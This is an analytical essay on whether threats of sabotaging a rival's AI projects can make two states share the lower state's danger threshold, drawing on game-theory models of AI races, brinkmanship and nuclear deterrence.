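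Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. This is a poor record for such a powerful country, but the figures do not show how many threats failed because the target doubted the promise and how many because it thought the threat was a bluff. Also, not every threat needs a stronger promise. In the formal model of *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, threats are widely useful, but assurances are needed only when war would result without them. If r is already 0.1 and crossing is worth −60, B complies without further reassurance.

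### How B could weaken the line

If B decides not to comply, it can try to make A's threat harder to carry out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could resist Chinese threats of sabotage. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects against attack, and make their progress hard for China to judge. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual threats of sabotage without clear red lines.

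Secrecy makes it harder for A to find a forbidden project, as it did when Iraq hid its nuclear work after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. B could divide its training among many small sites or put them underground. But if A cannot see what B is doing, it may attack even if B has not crossed the line. Secrecy therefore makes an attack less likely if B crosses the line and more likely if it complies, which weakens the threat, because the threat deters B only by making crossing riskier than complying. A might then fall back on the earlier line on chips that Abecassis favours, which B would find even harder to accept as a safety measure.

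Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher and one of Rehman's co-authors, fears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual threats of this kind would be dangerously unstable. He expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived. The co-authors write that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

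Hardening changes A's decision by making an attack less likely to succeed. If B's defences cut the chance of success from one half to one quarter, the chance of catastrophe at which A would attack doubles. Spreading the work over many sites has a similar effect. But both measures take time, and A can see its chances getting worse, so it may attack before B finishes, at a level of danger it would otherwise have tolerated for longer.

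Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that B could protect itself soon. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centres that house it are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A determined state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If they are right, B is unlikely to weaken A's line by hardening its data centres in the near term, although the line would weaken if developers learned to train advanced systems on scattered or less specialised equipment.

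A threat of retaliation also raises A's action threshold, because attacking would do A more harm. B may then think an attack less likely. Once B puts the chance below one half, it expects to gain from crossing, and it crosses even if it trusts A's promise completely.

B could also try to build AI that can protect it before A acts. Mazarr argues that a state which gets to superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A would attack if it had time, but sees an even chance of finishing first. The chance of an attack falls to 40 per cent, and crossing is worth 20 to B. A 38 per cent chance of finishing first would be enough to make crossing worthwhile. This is the most direct way a threat could speed up the race, because B is in danger only between crossing the line and becoming able to defend itself, and every month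 spent on safety tests would lengthen that period.

Whether B could win such a sprint depends on how suddenly it would gain a decisive advantage. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would give A ample time to interfere. Mazarr's own forecast also counts against the sprint, because if superintelligence emerges unevenly and through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, B might never suddenly become safe from attack.

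The threat can also speed B up only if B has been holding something back. If B's companies are already competing as fast as money and chips allow, they can't go much faster, although the government could give them more of both or drop its safety rules. The effect would be largest if B were still undecided about racing. A threat could weaken the people in B's government who favoured caution, because their advice would match a rival's demand. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat might face accusations of giving in to blackmail, though they add that opposition to war could push the president towards negotiating.

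Small acts of sabotage might make it harder for B to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states respond to a rival's project with escalating interventions, to show growing discomfort and a readiness to go further. In a 1953 paper on Korea that Jervis quotes, American intelligence analysts judged that the Communist powers would probably accept an armistice if, before any new attack, they faced a clear choice between concessions and serious military losses. But the analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to make the choice that clear in advance, and that once the attack had begun, the Communist powers' prestige would be at stake and concessions would be harder. Similarly, a leader in B who might have quietly shelved a project could find it impossible to do so a week after A had sabotaged it.

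### What hardening reveals about B

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame threats for tension that comes from the race itself. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early attacks even if no one had drawn a red line. They regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as the aggressive act, and a threat to sabotage it as self-defence. They also recommend talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation, which they expect to make attacks less likely.

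The reply is convincing if A would attack sooner or later anyway, because sabotage without warning would hardly make B trust A more. It is less convincing if A would have tolerated level 6 in the end, because the threat then gives B a new reason to fear A. A announces its line before it knows how B will respond, so it may not know which situation it is in.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that hardening slows B by diverting resources from research also has limits. In the example above, B gains 20 from halving the chance that an attack succeeds, so it would harden if the resources required were worth less than 20 to it. Whether the race slows depends on where those resources come from. A company with a fixed budget would have less to spend on research, but a government that believes it is under threat can enlarge the budget.

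Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if B hardens its projects and rejects transparency and negotiations even after limited sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They rightly do not infer this from hardening alone, because a frightened state also has good reason to protect itself from a state that has threatened it. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be aggressive or frightened, and that an aggressive B would have a 90 per cent chance of hardening its data centres and a frightened B an 80 per cent chance. If B hardens, A should raise its estimate that B is aggressive only from 50 to 53 per cent.

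Experts recommend the same measures for different purposes. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and formally commit not to attack China's, as part of a strategy of mutual restraint. Wildeford and Delaney's strategy of hardening and secrecy would instead keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. From outside, the construction work for either strategy might look much the same.

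Refusing inspections is better evidence, and A learns most from a refusal when it has already given B good reason to comply. Suppose an aggressive B would refuse 90 per cent of the time. A frightened B might refuse 60 per cent of the time if it feared that inspectors would help A choose targets, and a refusal would then raise A's estimate that B is aggressive only to 63 per cent. If A had made inspections safe enough that a frightened B would refuse only 20 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 84 per cent.

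Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought it would be good for both sides if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a less vulnerable state would have less reason to fear cooperating. He adds that a state can also use such protection to shield hostile acts. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a hardened data centre protects the work that A wants to stop, rather than a weapon that its owner hopes never to use. If A fears domination, it matters a great deal whether B is hardening out of fear or ambition. If A fears loss of control, knowing that B is only afraid would do little to reassure it, and A may still attack.

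## The case that the less fearful state sets the pace

If A cannot stop B's project, A's danger threshold slows only A, and the binding threshold is B's, at level 8. Mazarr and his RAND co-authors do not find MAIM's threat of sabotage credible, so they think the great powers are already close to this position.

American opponents of a pause often make this argument. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* recounts the response from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The think tank noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

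B's judgement determines how far AI advances, whether A stops or follows. But if A stops, B may take longer to reach level 8, since it has less need to hurry without a close competitor.

### Brinkmanship over a shared risk

Cold War strategists wondered how one nuclear state could pressure another if carrying out its threat would destroy both. Schelling answered that a state could raise the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controlled. In *Arms and Influence*, he pictured two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither would jump, but one could frighten the other by moving onto loose ground. This tactic is brinkmanship, and Schelling described the contest as a competition in risk-taking. The climber willing to stand closer to the edge tends to get his way.

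How much risk of disaster a state will accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a state values winning at 100, backing down at 20 and disaster at −100. If the chance of disaster is r, holding on is worth 100 − 200r, which beats backing down when r is below 40 per cent. A second state that values disaster at −300, but the other outcomes the same, backs down at 20 per cent. As the risk rises, the second state therefore backs down first, although disaster would ruin both. Robert Powell, a political scientist who later put brinkmanship into formal game theory, allowed for each state's uncertainty about how much risk the other would bear, so the less resolute state can sometimes win.

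In an AI race, losing control of AI would be a disaster for both states, and the one that fears it less can keep going until the other gives up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. A government that thought losing the AI race was worse than risking loss of control would push AI development further than one that did not.

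But A and B may accept the same risk and disagree about the odds. Suppose both would accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which A thinks they will reach at level 6 and B at level 9. B will then keep going after A stops, even though it is no bolder. A also can't frighten B into stopping by threatening to race too, because B may dislike the competition but won't see much danger in it. Brinkmanship works only on an opponent who believes in the risk, so A has little leverage in a contest over AI itself.

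### What the racing models assume

Most formal models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes that paper's model, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 that determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster if it wins. Because safety slows a competitor down, each has a reason to cut it, and each cut gives the others a reason to cut theirs. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a competitor minds another winning. It compares cases where competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and the danger can grow when they know more about their rivals. A disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0, so it is never worse than total defeat.

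*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and it allows disaster to be worse than losing the race. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country which holds back while its rival accelerates comes first a quarter of the time. Accelerating while the rival holds back then adds 20 to a country's expected prize. If the expected loss from the extra danger is below 20, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the expected loss is above 20, both holding back is also stable, provided each trusts the other to do so.

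Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks, and list this as a limitation of their model. Suppose instead that A puts the harm from acceleration at 50 and B puts it at 10. If A holds back, B gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it accelerates. Once B accelerates, A gets 10 by accelerating and −10 by holding back, so it accelerates too. If A put the harm at 500, both of these payoffs would fall by 450, so it would still accelerate. One country that sees little danger is therefore enough to make both accelerate, however much danger the other sees.

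This happens because one accelerating country creates the full danger, so A cannot reduce it by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a similar result for the moment of deployment. Suppose deployment costs a state 10 and has an even chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. If a state expects its rival to deploy anyway, it gains by going first once the prize exceeds 20, whatever a catastrophe would cost. But if a catastrophe would cost each state 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 120. Between 20 and 120, which the paper calls the suicide region, a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by waiting. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 extends the region to 1,020 without deterring either state. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that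 waits survives, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike first.

The same paper covers the case where each state trusts its own AI more than its rival's. If A gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and B's a 45 per cent chance, A deploys once the prize exceeds 10 instead of 20. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, A deploys for any prize at all, so greater fear makes it race harder. This effect depends on A thinking its own AI is safer than B's. If A thinks level 5 is equally dangerous whoever builds it, it has no such reason to hurry.

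Restraint has better prospects when it lowers the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose shared danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, because the leader gains from a brief pause even against a rival that never slows down. In the middle range, racing and joint restraint are both stable, but a firm cannot bring about joint restraint just by slowing down. In one example, the leader gets a payoff of 0.340 if it lets a rival that never slows down catch up, and 0.345 if it keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But both firms in the model face the same known danger, so it does not cover a case in which one state thinks the danger is high and the other thinks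 it is low.

A's restraint may also slow B a little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, the others also slow down, but by less than they would under a common limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race. A's restraint might therefore gain some time, but it would not change the level at which B thinks AI becomes dangerous.

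Of these models, only *Strategic Preemption* lets the players hold different beliefs about danger, and those beliefs are about the quality of each side's precautions. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article by Nicholas Emery-Xu and two co-authors, as being about players who are unsure of one another's capabilities, which would make it less close to the case of A and B than its title suggests.

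### When only one state fears losing control

Edward Roussel and his co-authors model two states that each choose to pause or race in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. Racing makes a state likelier to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The choice depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
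- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead

A state that pauses can still win in this model, and it wins safely, so pausing is more like careful development than like A's halt at level 4.

There are four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony the harm from losing control is so great that both states pause, and in Preemption it is small enough that both race. In Trust each state will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

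Subversion can occur even when the two states are equally afraid. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and the frontrunner would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If both rate the harm from losing control at 2, the frontrunner pauses, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. The frontrunner accepts its smaller chance of winning because pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

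The paper uses the same cost for both states and leaves differing beliefs for future work, but the formulas in its appendix also work with a separate cost for each state. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, a state will pause if its rival pauses once its own cost exceeds about 1.6, and will pause even if its rival races once that cost exceeds about 8.9.

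If B's cost is below 1.6, B races whatever A does. A then races too if its own cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, although it would have paused alongside a more cautious rival. If A's cost is above 8.9, A pauses alone, which reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. This is the strongest version of the case that B sets the pace, because even extreme caution by A removes only about a fifth of the risk.

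The result changes if B is moderately worried, with a cost between 1.6 and 8.9, and A's cost is above 8.9. B can then count on A to pause, and it prefers to pause too. If both costs were in the middle range, the two states might race out of mistrust, but here A's greater fear prevents the race without any threat. On these numbers, the less fearful state sets the pace only if its cost is below 1.6.

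The outcome also depends on which state is ahead. If B has the 90 per cent lead, it will pause whenever A does, even with a cost of 0, because racing would endanger a prize it already expects to win. If A has that lead, B races unless its cost is above about 3.7. A cautious state is therefore more likely to end up pausing alone when it is ahead than when it is behind.

These results are only a rough guide to a dispute about danger thresholds. The model uses the same number, 0.15, for the danger of racing and for the speed that racing gains. It can therefore represent a B that minds a catastrophe less than A does, but it can't directly represent a B that thinks a catastrophe is less likely. The mutual pause is also attractive to B partly because it leaves B an even chance of winning, and A's actual demand might not leave B that chance.

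### Why a frightened state might act instead

The choice between pausing and racing leaves out sabotage. Suppose the two states are equally capable again and A rates the harm from losing control at 20. A's expected payoff is −2.3 if B races while A pauses, and 0.5 if both pause. Using sabotage to force B to pause would therefore raise A's payoff by 2.8, nearly three times what A would gain from a safe win. If A rated the harm at 9, the increase would be 1.4. The fear that makes A reluctant to race also makes it more willing to sabotage B's project.

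*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the curse by adding random error to each party's judgement of a project. If the project is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each of two states has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly favouring it, and there is a 29 per cent chance that at least one does. The power to sabotage reverses the curse, because either state can then block the project. If the project is beneficial by the same amount, there is also a 29 per cent chance that at least one state mistakenly blocks it.

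A's veto is harder to use than some that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, such as a permanent member's power to block a United Nations Security Council resolution by voting against it. B's project continues unless A takes action, which might fail or start a war. To enforce its threshold, A therefore has to enter another contest of brinkmanship, in which the shared disaster is war.

A has a better chance in this contest, because B has no obvious reason to fear war less than A does. Suppose each state counts war as a loss of 10, while A counts losing control as a loss of 20 and B counts it as 0.5. A would accept up to a 26 per cent chance of war to make B pause, while B would accept only about 1 per cent to keep racing. Even if stopping meant giving up the prize for good, B would accept only 6 per cent. The state that is more cautious about AI is therefore more willing to risk war over it. This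 helps A only if B recognises how frightened A is and believes that A could act on that fear.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. By then B's project would no longer look harmless, but A would have very little time to stop it.

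Sabotage might not give the more cautious state a veto, because its rival can use it too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. If they play only once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage because each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes, makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended).

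In the one-shot game, then, neither state needs to fear AI to attack the other's project. B might sabotage A simply to stay ahead, and A could not end the attacks by stopping at level 4. Stopping could even make A's threshold harder to enforce, because if B goes on to level 6, it may gain cyber defences that A's older systems cannot penetrate. A cautious state that intends to attack may therefore have to do so soon after it stops, or keep developing the tools it would need to attack later.

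## Whether a nuclear-armed rival would believe the threat

B has reason to stop at A's line only if it believes that A could wreck its project, would be willing to, and would act in time. People who expect the lower threshold to govern both states think a rival would believe all three, while those who expect the less fearful state to determine how far both go doubt that it would. The doubts are strongest when B has nuclear weapons, because A's attack might then start a war as terrible as anything A fears from AI.

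### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading states already have the means for sabotage, so A would not have to start from nothing when B crossed the line. They describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. An unsigned reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, even counts stealing a rival's AI model as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two states. Theft might ease a fear of domination, but if A fears loss of control, it makes matters worse, because two states would then hold the dangerous system.

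Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow B down. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, and B's AI hardware would be more varied and run by several operators. Abecassis also cites tabletop exercises simulating an AI race between the United States and China, in which the two sides commonly sabotage each other but both keep advancing at a reduced speed. Abecassis had not yet seen even military strikes halt AI development in these games, but admits that the sample is small.

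If A's interference sets B back three months in every six, a two-year project takes four years. A state that fears domination can use the extra two years to catch up. But a state that fears loss of control benefits only if someone uses the time to find a reliable method of control or negotiate a halt; otherwise it faces the same danger later. Hendrycks and Khoja would settle for delay, because they want MAIM to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

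The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that A would have too many targets to strike. As Mazarr restates the point, neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller adds that the American AI industry is already hard to cripple because of its size and diversity.

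But Mueller also warns defenders that protecting most of a system may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the weak points that remain. A would not need to hit hundreds of sites if B's most advanced project depended on a handful, and Delaney describes computing power as very centralised at present. The number of targets depends on what A wants to prevent. Interrupting one intelligence recursion in one enormous data centre is a much smaller task than keeping a whole country below level 5 for a decade, during which B could rebuild what A destroyed.

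Delaney also suggests a form of sabotage that leaves the project running. A could tamper with B's models, or only claim to have, and B might then hesitate to use them for sensitive military work. That hesitation could be enough to prevent domination. The sabotage would be useless against loss of control, because B would still have the system and one more reason to doubt its behaviour.

### Whether A would dare to attack

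Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM is that B can deter the attack. They point to the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project would therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would carry more. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States could mistake a sincere threat for a bluff.

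B's threat to retaliate is hard to believe too, since few people would expect a government to start a nuclear war over a spoiled training run. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited, subtle or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance which ones. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter A either. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might happily accept an exchange in which each side damages the other's AI projects, because its rival has more to lose.

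A is therefore most likely to carry out small, deniable attacks, which Mueller expects to have more limited effects. A has the most reason to avoid the attacks that could stop B. If B understands this, it may plan for constant minor disruption and carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage makes a project a worse investment whoever the saboteur is. That is a fair point about denial, but A can't easily combine an open threat with a secret attack. If A has warned that it will disable any level-5 system, and B's level-5 system fails a week later, B will probably blame A even without forensic evidence.

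Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is unmistakable, the victim can see who did it, and the victim's retaliation is very likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard because MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. Pre-emption avoids some of the technical requirements, but it requires more resolve from A. A would have to strike while it was still unharmed and its fears might prove mistaken, whereas a state that retaliates for a nuclear attack has already lost its cities. Mazarr argues that this reliance on striking first inverts the Cold War arrangement, in which peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it.

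### Whether nuclear weapons remove the need to attack

In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with vastly superior AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on matters it considers vital. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. B could escape that danger only if its AI made possible either a first strike that disabled all of A's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

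Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and B could never rehearse it under real conditions. A could also make the strike harder by using decoys, making random choices that no intelligence can predict, and adding more ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what a modest arsenal can do. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped its weapons programme.

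If Fearon is right, A can protect its independence with weapons it already has, and it has much less reason to attack B's data centres out of fear of domination. A is also limited in what it can achieve by threats, because B can respond to coercion over something it values highly by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which the bids are risks of nuclear war and the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional power.

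Hendrycks and Khoja think that if only one state had superintelligence, it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies that anyone who assumes AI could do anything physics allows can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

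But A's leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong, so A could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Fearon's argument makes A's threat less credible only to the extent that A's leaders accept it and B knows they do.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how such beliefs might lead to war. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks. According to a summary in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430*, their framework has four variables:

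- the shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger

The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result.

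Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest a reason for their finding. A state that already has AGI could probably attack more effectively and protect itself better against retaliation, while a state that is behind would be starting a conflict with a rival that may soon be stronger. MAIM relies mainly on threats from the state that is behind. Burdette and Demelash's finding implies that A's threat is more believable if A is ahead, stops at level 4, and uses its lead to keep B from going further. If B is ahead, B is more likely than A to attack, to keep others from catching up.

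### Whether fear of extinction would outweigh fear of nuclear war

These arguments are mostly about power between states. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security by acting on their own. A's nuclear weapons might not deter such a system, because it has no cities to lose. Fear of extinction could therefore make A willing to take risks that fear of falling behind would not justify.

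Suppose A counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100. An attack on B's project has a 10 per cent chance of starting one, which is an expected loss of 10, and a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger from AI. If A fears domination and counts it as a loss of 50, attacking is worthwhile only if A puts the chance of domination above 40 per cent. If A fears extinction and counts it as a loss of 1,000, attacking is worthwhile above 2 per cent. If sabotage removes the danger only 10 per cent of the time, because it usually just delays B, the extinction threshold rises to 10 per cent and an attack to prevent domination is never worthwhile.

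The result depends heavily on setting the loss from extinction at 1,000. To someone who cares about all future generations, extinction may be far more than ten times as bad as a nuclear war that leaves survivors. But to a head of government, either event could mean the end of the country, the regime and the leader's own family. If A counts both as a loss of 100, it needs a 20 per cent chance of extinction before it attacks.

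Leaders may also refuse to gamble on a small probability, even when the expected losses favour it. Wildeford and Delaney think a state would need very high confidence in AI's strategic importance before it risked war, and a 2 per cent estimate of extinction falls far short of that. A's leaders would be choosing to risk nuclear war, which every general staff already understands, immediately and by their own act, to avoid a disputed disaster that might never happen.

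State A would have another reason to delay an attack. A system that B cannot control also endangers B, so A can hope that B will become frightened and stop without being forced. A state that fears domination cannot hope for this, because it fears B's success. Fear of extinction therefore makes an attack easier to justify but also easier to postpone, and A's threat is credible only to the extent that A is willing to act before the danger arrives.

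### Whether A would act in time

An explicit red line can make a threat more credible, because backing down would embarrass A. But Mueller points out that it may also let an opponent approach the line safely, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away. If A forbids only research that runs entirely without people, B can automate 95 per cent of its research and still comply.

Abecassis objects that a line at full automation has A reacting at the last possible moment. Suppose A needs two months to detect and confirm a recursion, and another month to decide and attack. A has nine months to spare if the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence. But if it takes three weeks, as Abecassis fears it might, B will have superintelligence before A has confirmed that the recursion began.

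Detection could easily take longer than two months. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments that monitor chips, data centres and computing power could miss advances in algorithms, model design and data efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it built at much lower cost than leading American models. False alarms are just as serious. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and begins sabotage.

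Inspections would reduce both kinds of error, and under the MAIM proposal, threats would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because A can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. A could get around this by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until B let the inspectors in, but B would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and A would have to accept a greater risk of war.

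A's threat may also expire. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. According to Clark's summary, Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. If B takes this advice, an attack that would work today may fail in a few years. The table uses the earlier figures of 1,000 for the loss from extinction and 10 for the expected loss from attacking, and assumes that B's defences improve as its AI becomes more dangerous.

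| | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack works | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Danger at which attacking is worthwhile | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| A's estimate of the danger | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If A decides afresh each time whether to attack, it never does, even though its estimate of the danger has risen sixfold. B can then develop AI as far as it likes, as long as its defences improve at the same pace.

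A might look ahead instead. If it expects the danger to reach 6 per cent and believes that an attack now has an even chance of removing it for good, attacking now prevents an expected loss of 30 but causes a loss of 10. This is the classic motive for preventive war, and it would make A's threat most credible at the start, when B has done the least to deserve an attack. The motive is much weaker if Abecassis is right that sabotage only delays the danger, because A would then have to attack again in later years, against better defences each time.

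### What has happened as AI took over more AI research

By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, which MAIM is meant to keep from becoming fully automated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

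On 10 November Anthropic said, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

None of this is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from research in which AI assists people. But Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney warned about this kind of gradual approach, in which a speed-up builds without any single event that a rival could say crossed a line.

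Such a speed-up is also hard for a foreign government to track. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A foreign government without good spies would have had less evidence than METR did.

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project, or threatened to, in order to stop it. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Export controls are still the closest known measure. Here too, the leading state is the one trying to slow its rival, since the United States can restrict sales of advanced chips to China without attacking anything. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

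The absence of attacks so far is weak evidence about what a frightened state would do once its rival reached the threshold. Suppose an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that China would attack a fully automated American project. Suppose also that, if China were willing to attack at that point, there was only a 5 per cent chance it would have acted by now. China's inaction should then lower the observer's estimate from 50 to 49 per cent. Sabotage or warnings between governments might also have occurred in secret.

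China may also see little need to act while it is close behind. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that it was only about six months behind the United States, and according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden and serious strategic setback. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and use it better. This would explain inaction by a state that fears domination, but not by one that fears extinction, because an uncontrolled system is no less dangerous when the runner-up is close.

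The lack of public threats is more informative than the lack of attacks. A state that planned to enforce a line at fully automated AI research would have good reason to say so while people were still involved in the research, since a warning can deter only if it comes before the act. There is also no public sign that an unspoken threat has slowed the work. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that they never expected MAIM to slow research in which AI merely assists.

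A harder test would come if a lab handed the whole process to its models and rival governments knew it. If a China willing to attack had an 80 per cent chance of doing so within six months, and six months passed without an attack, the observer's estimate of the probability that China is willing should fall from 49 to about 16 per cent.

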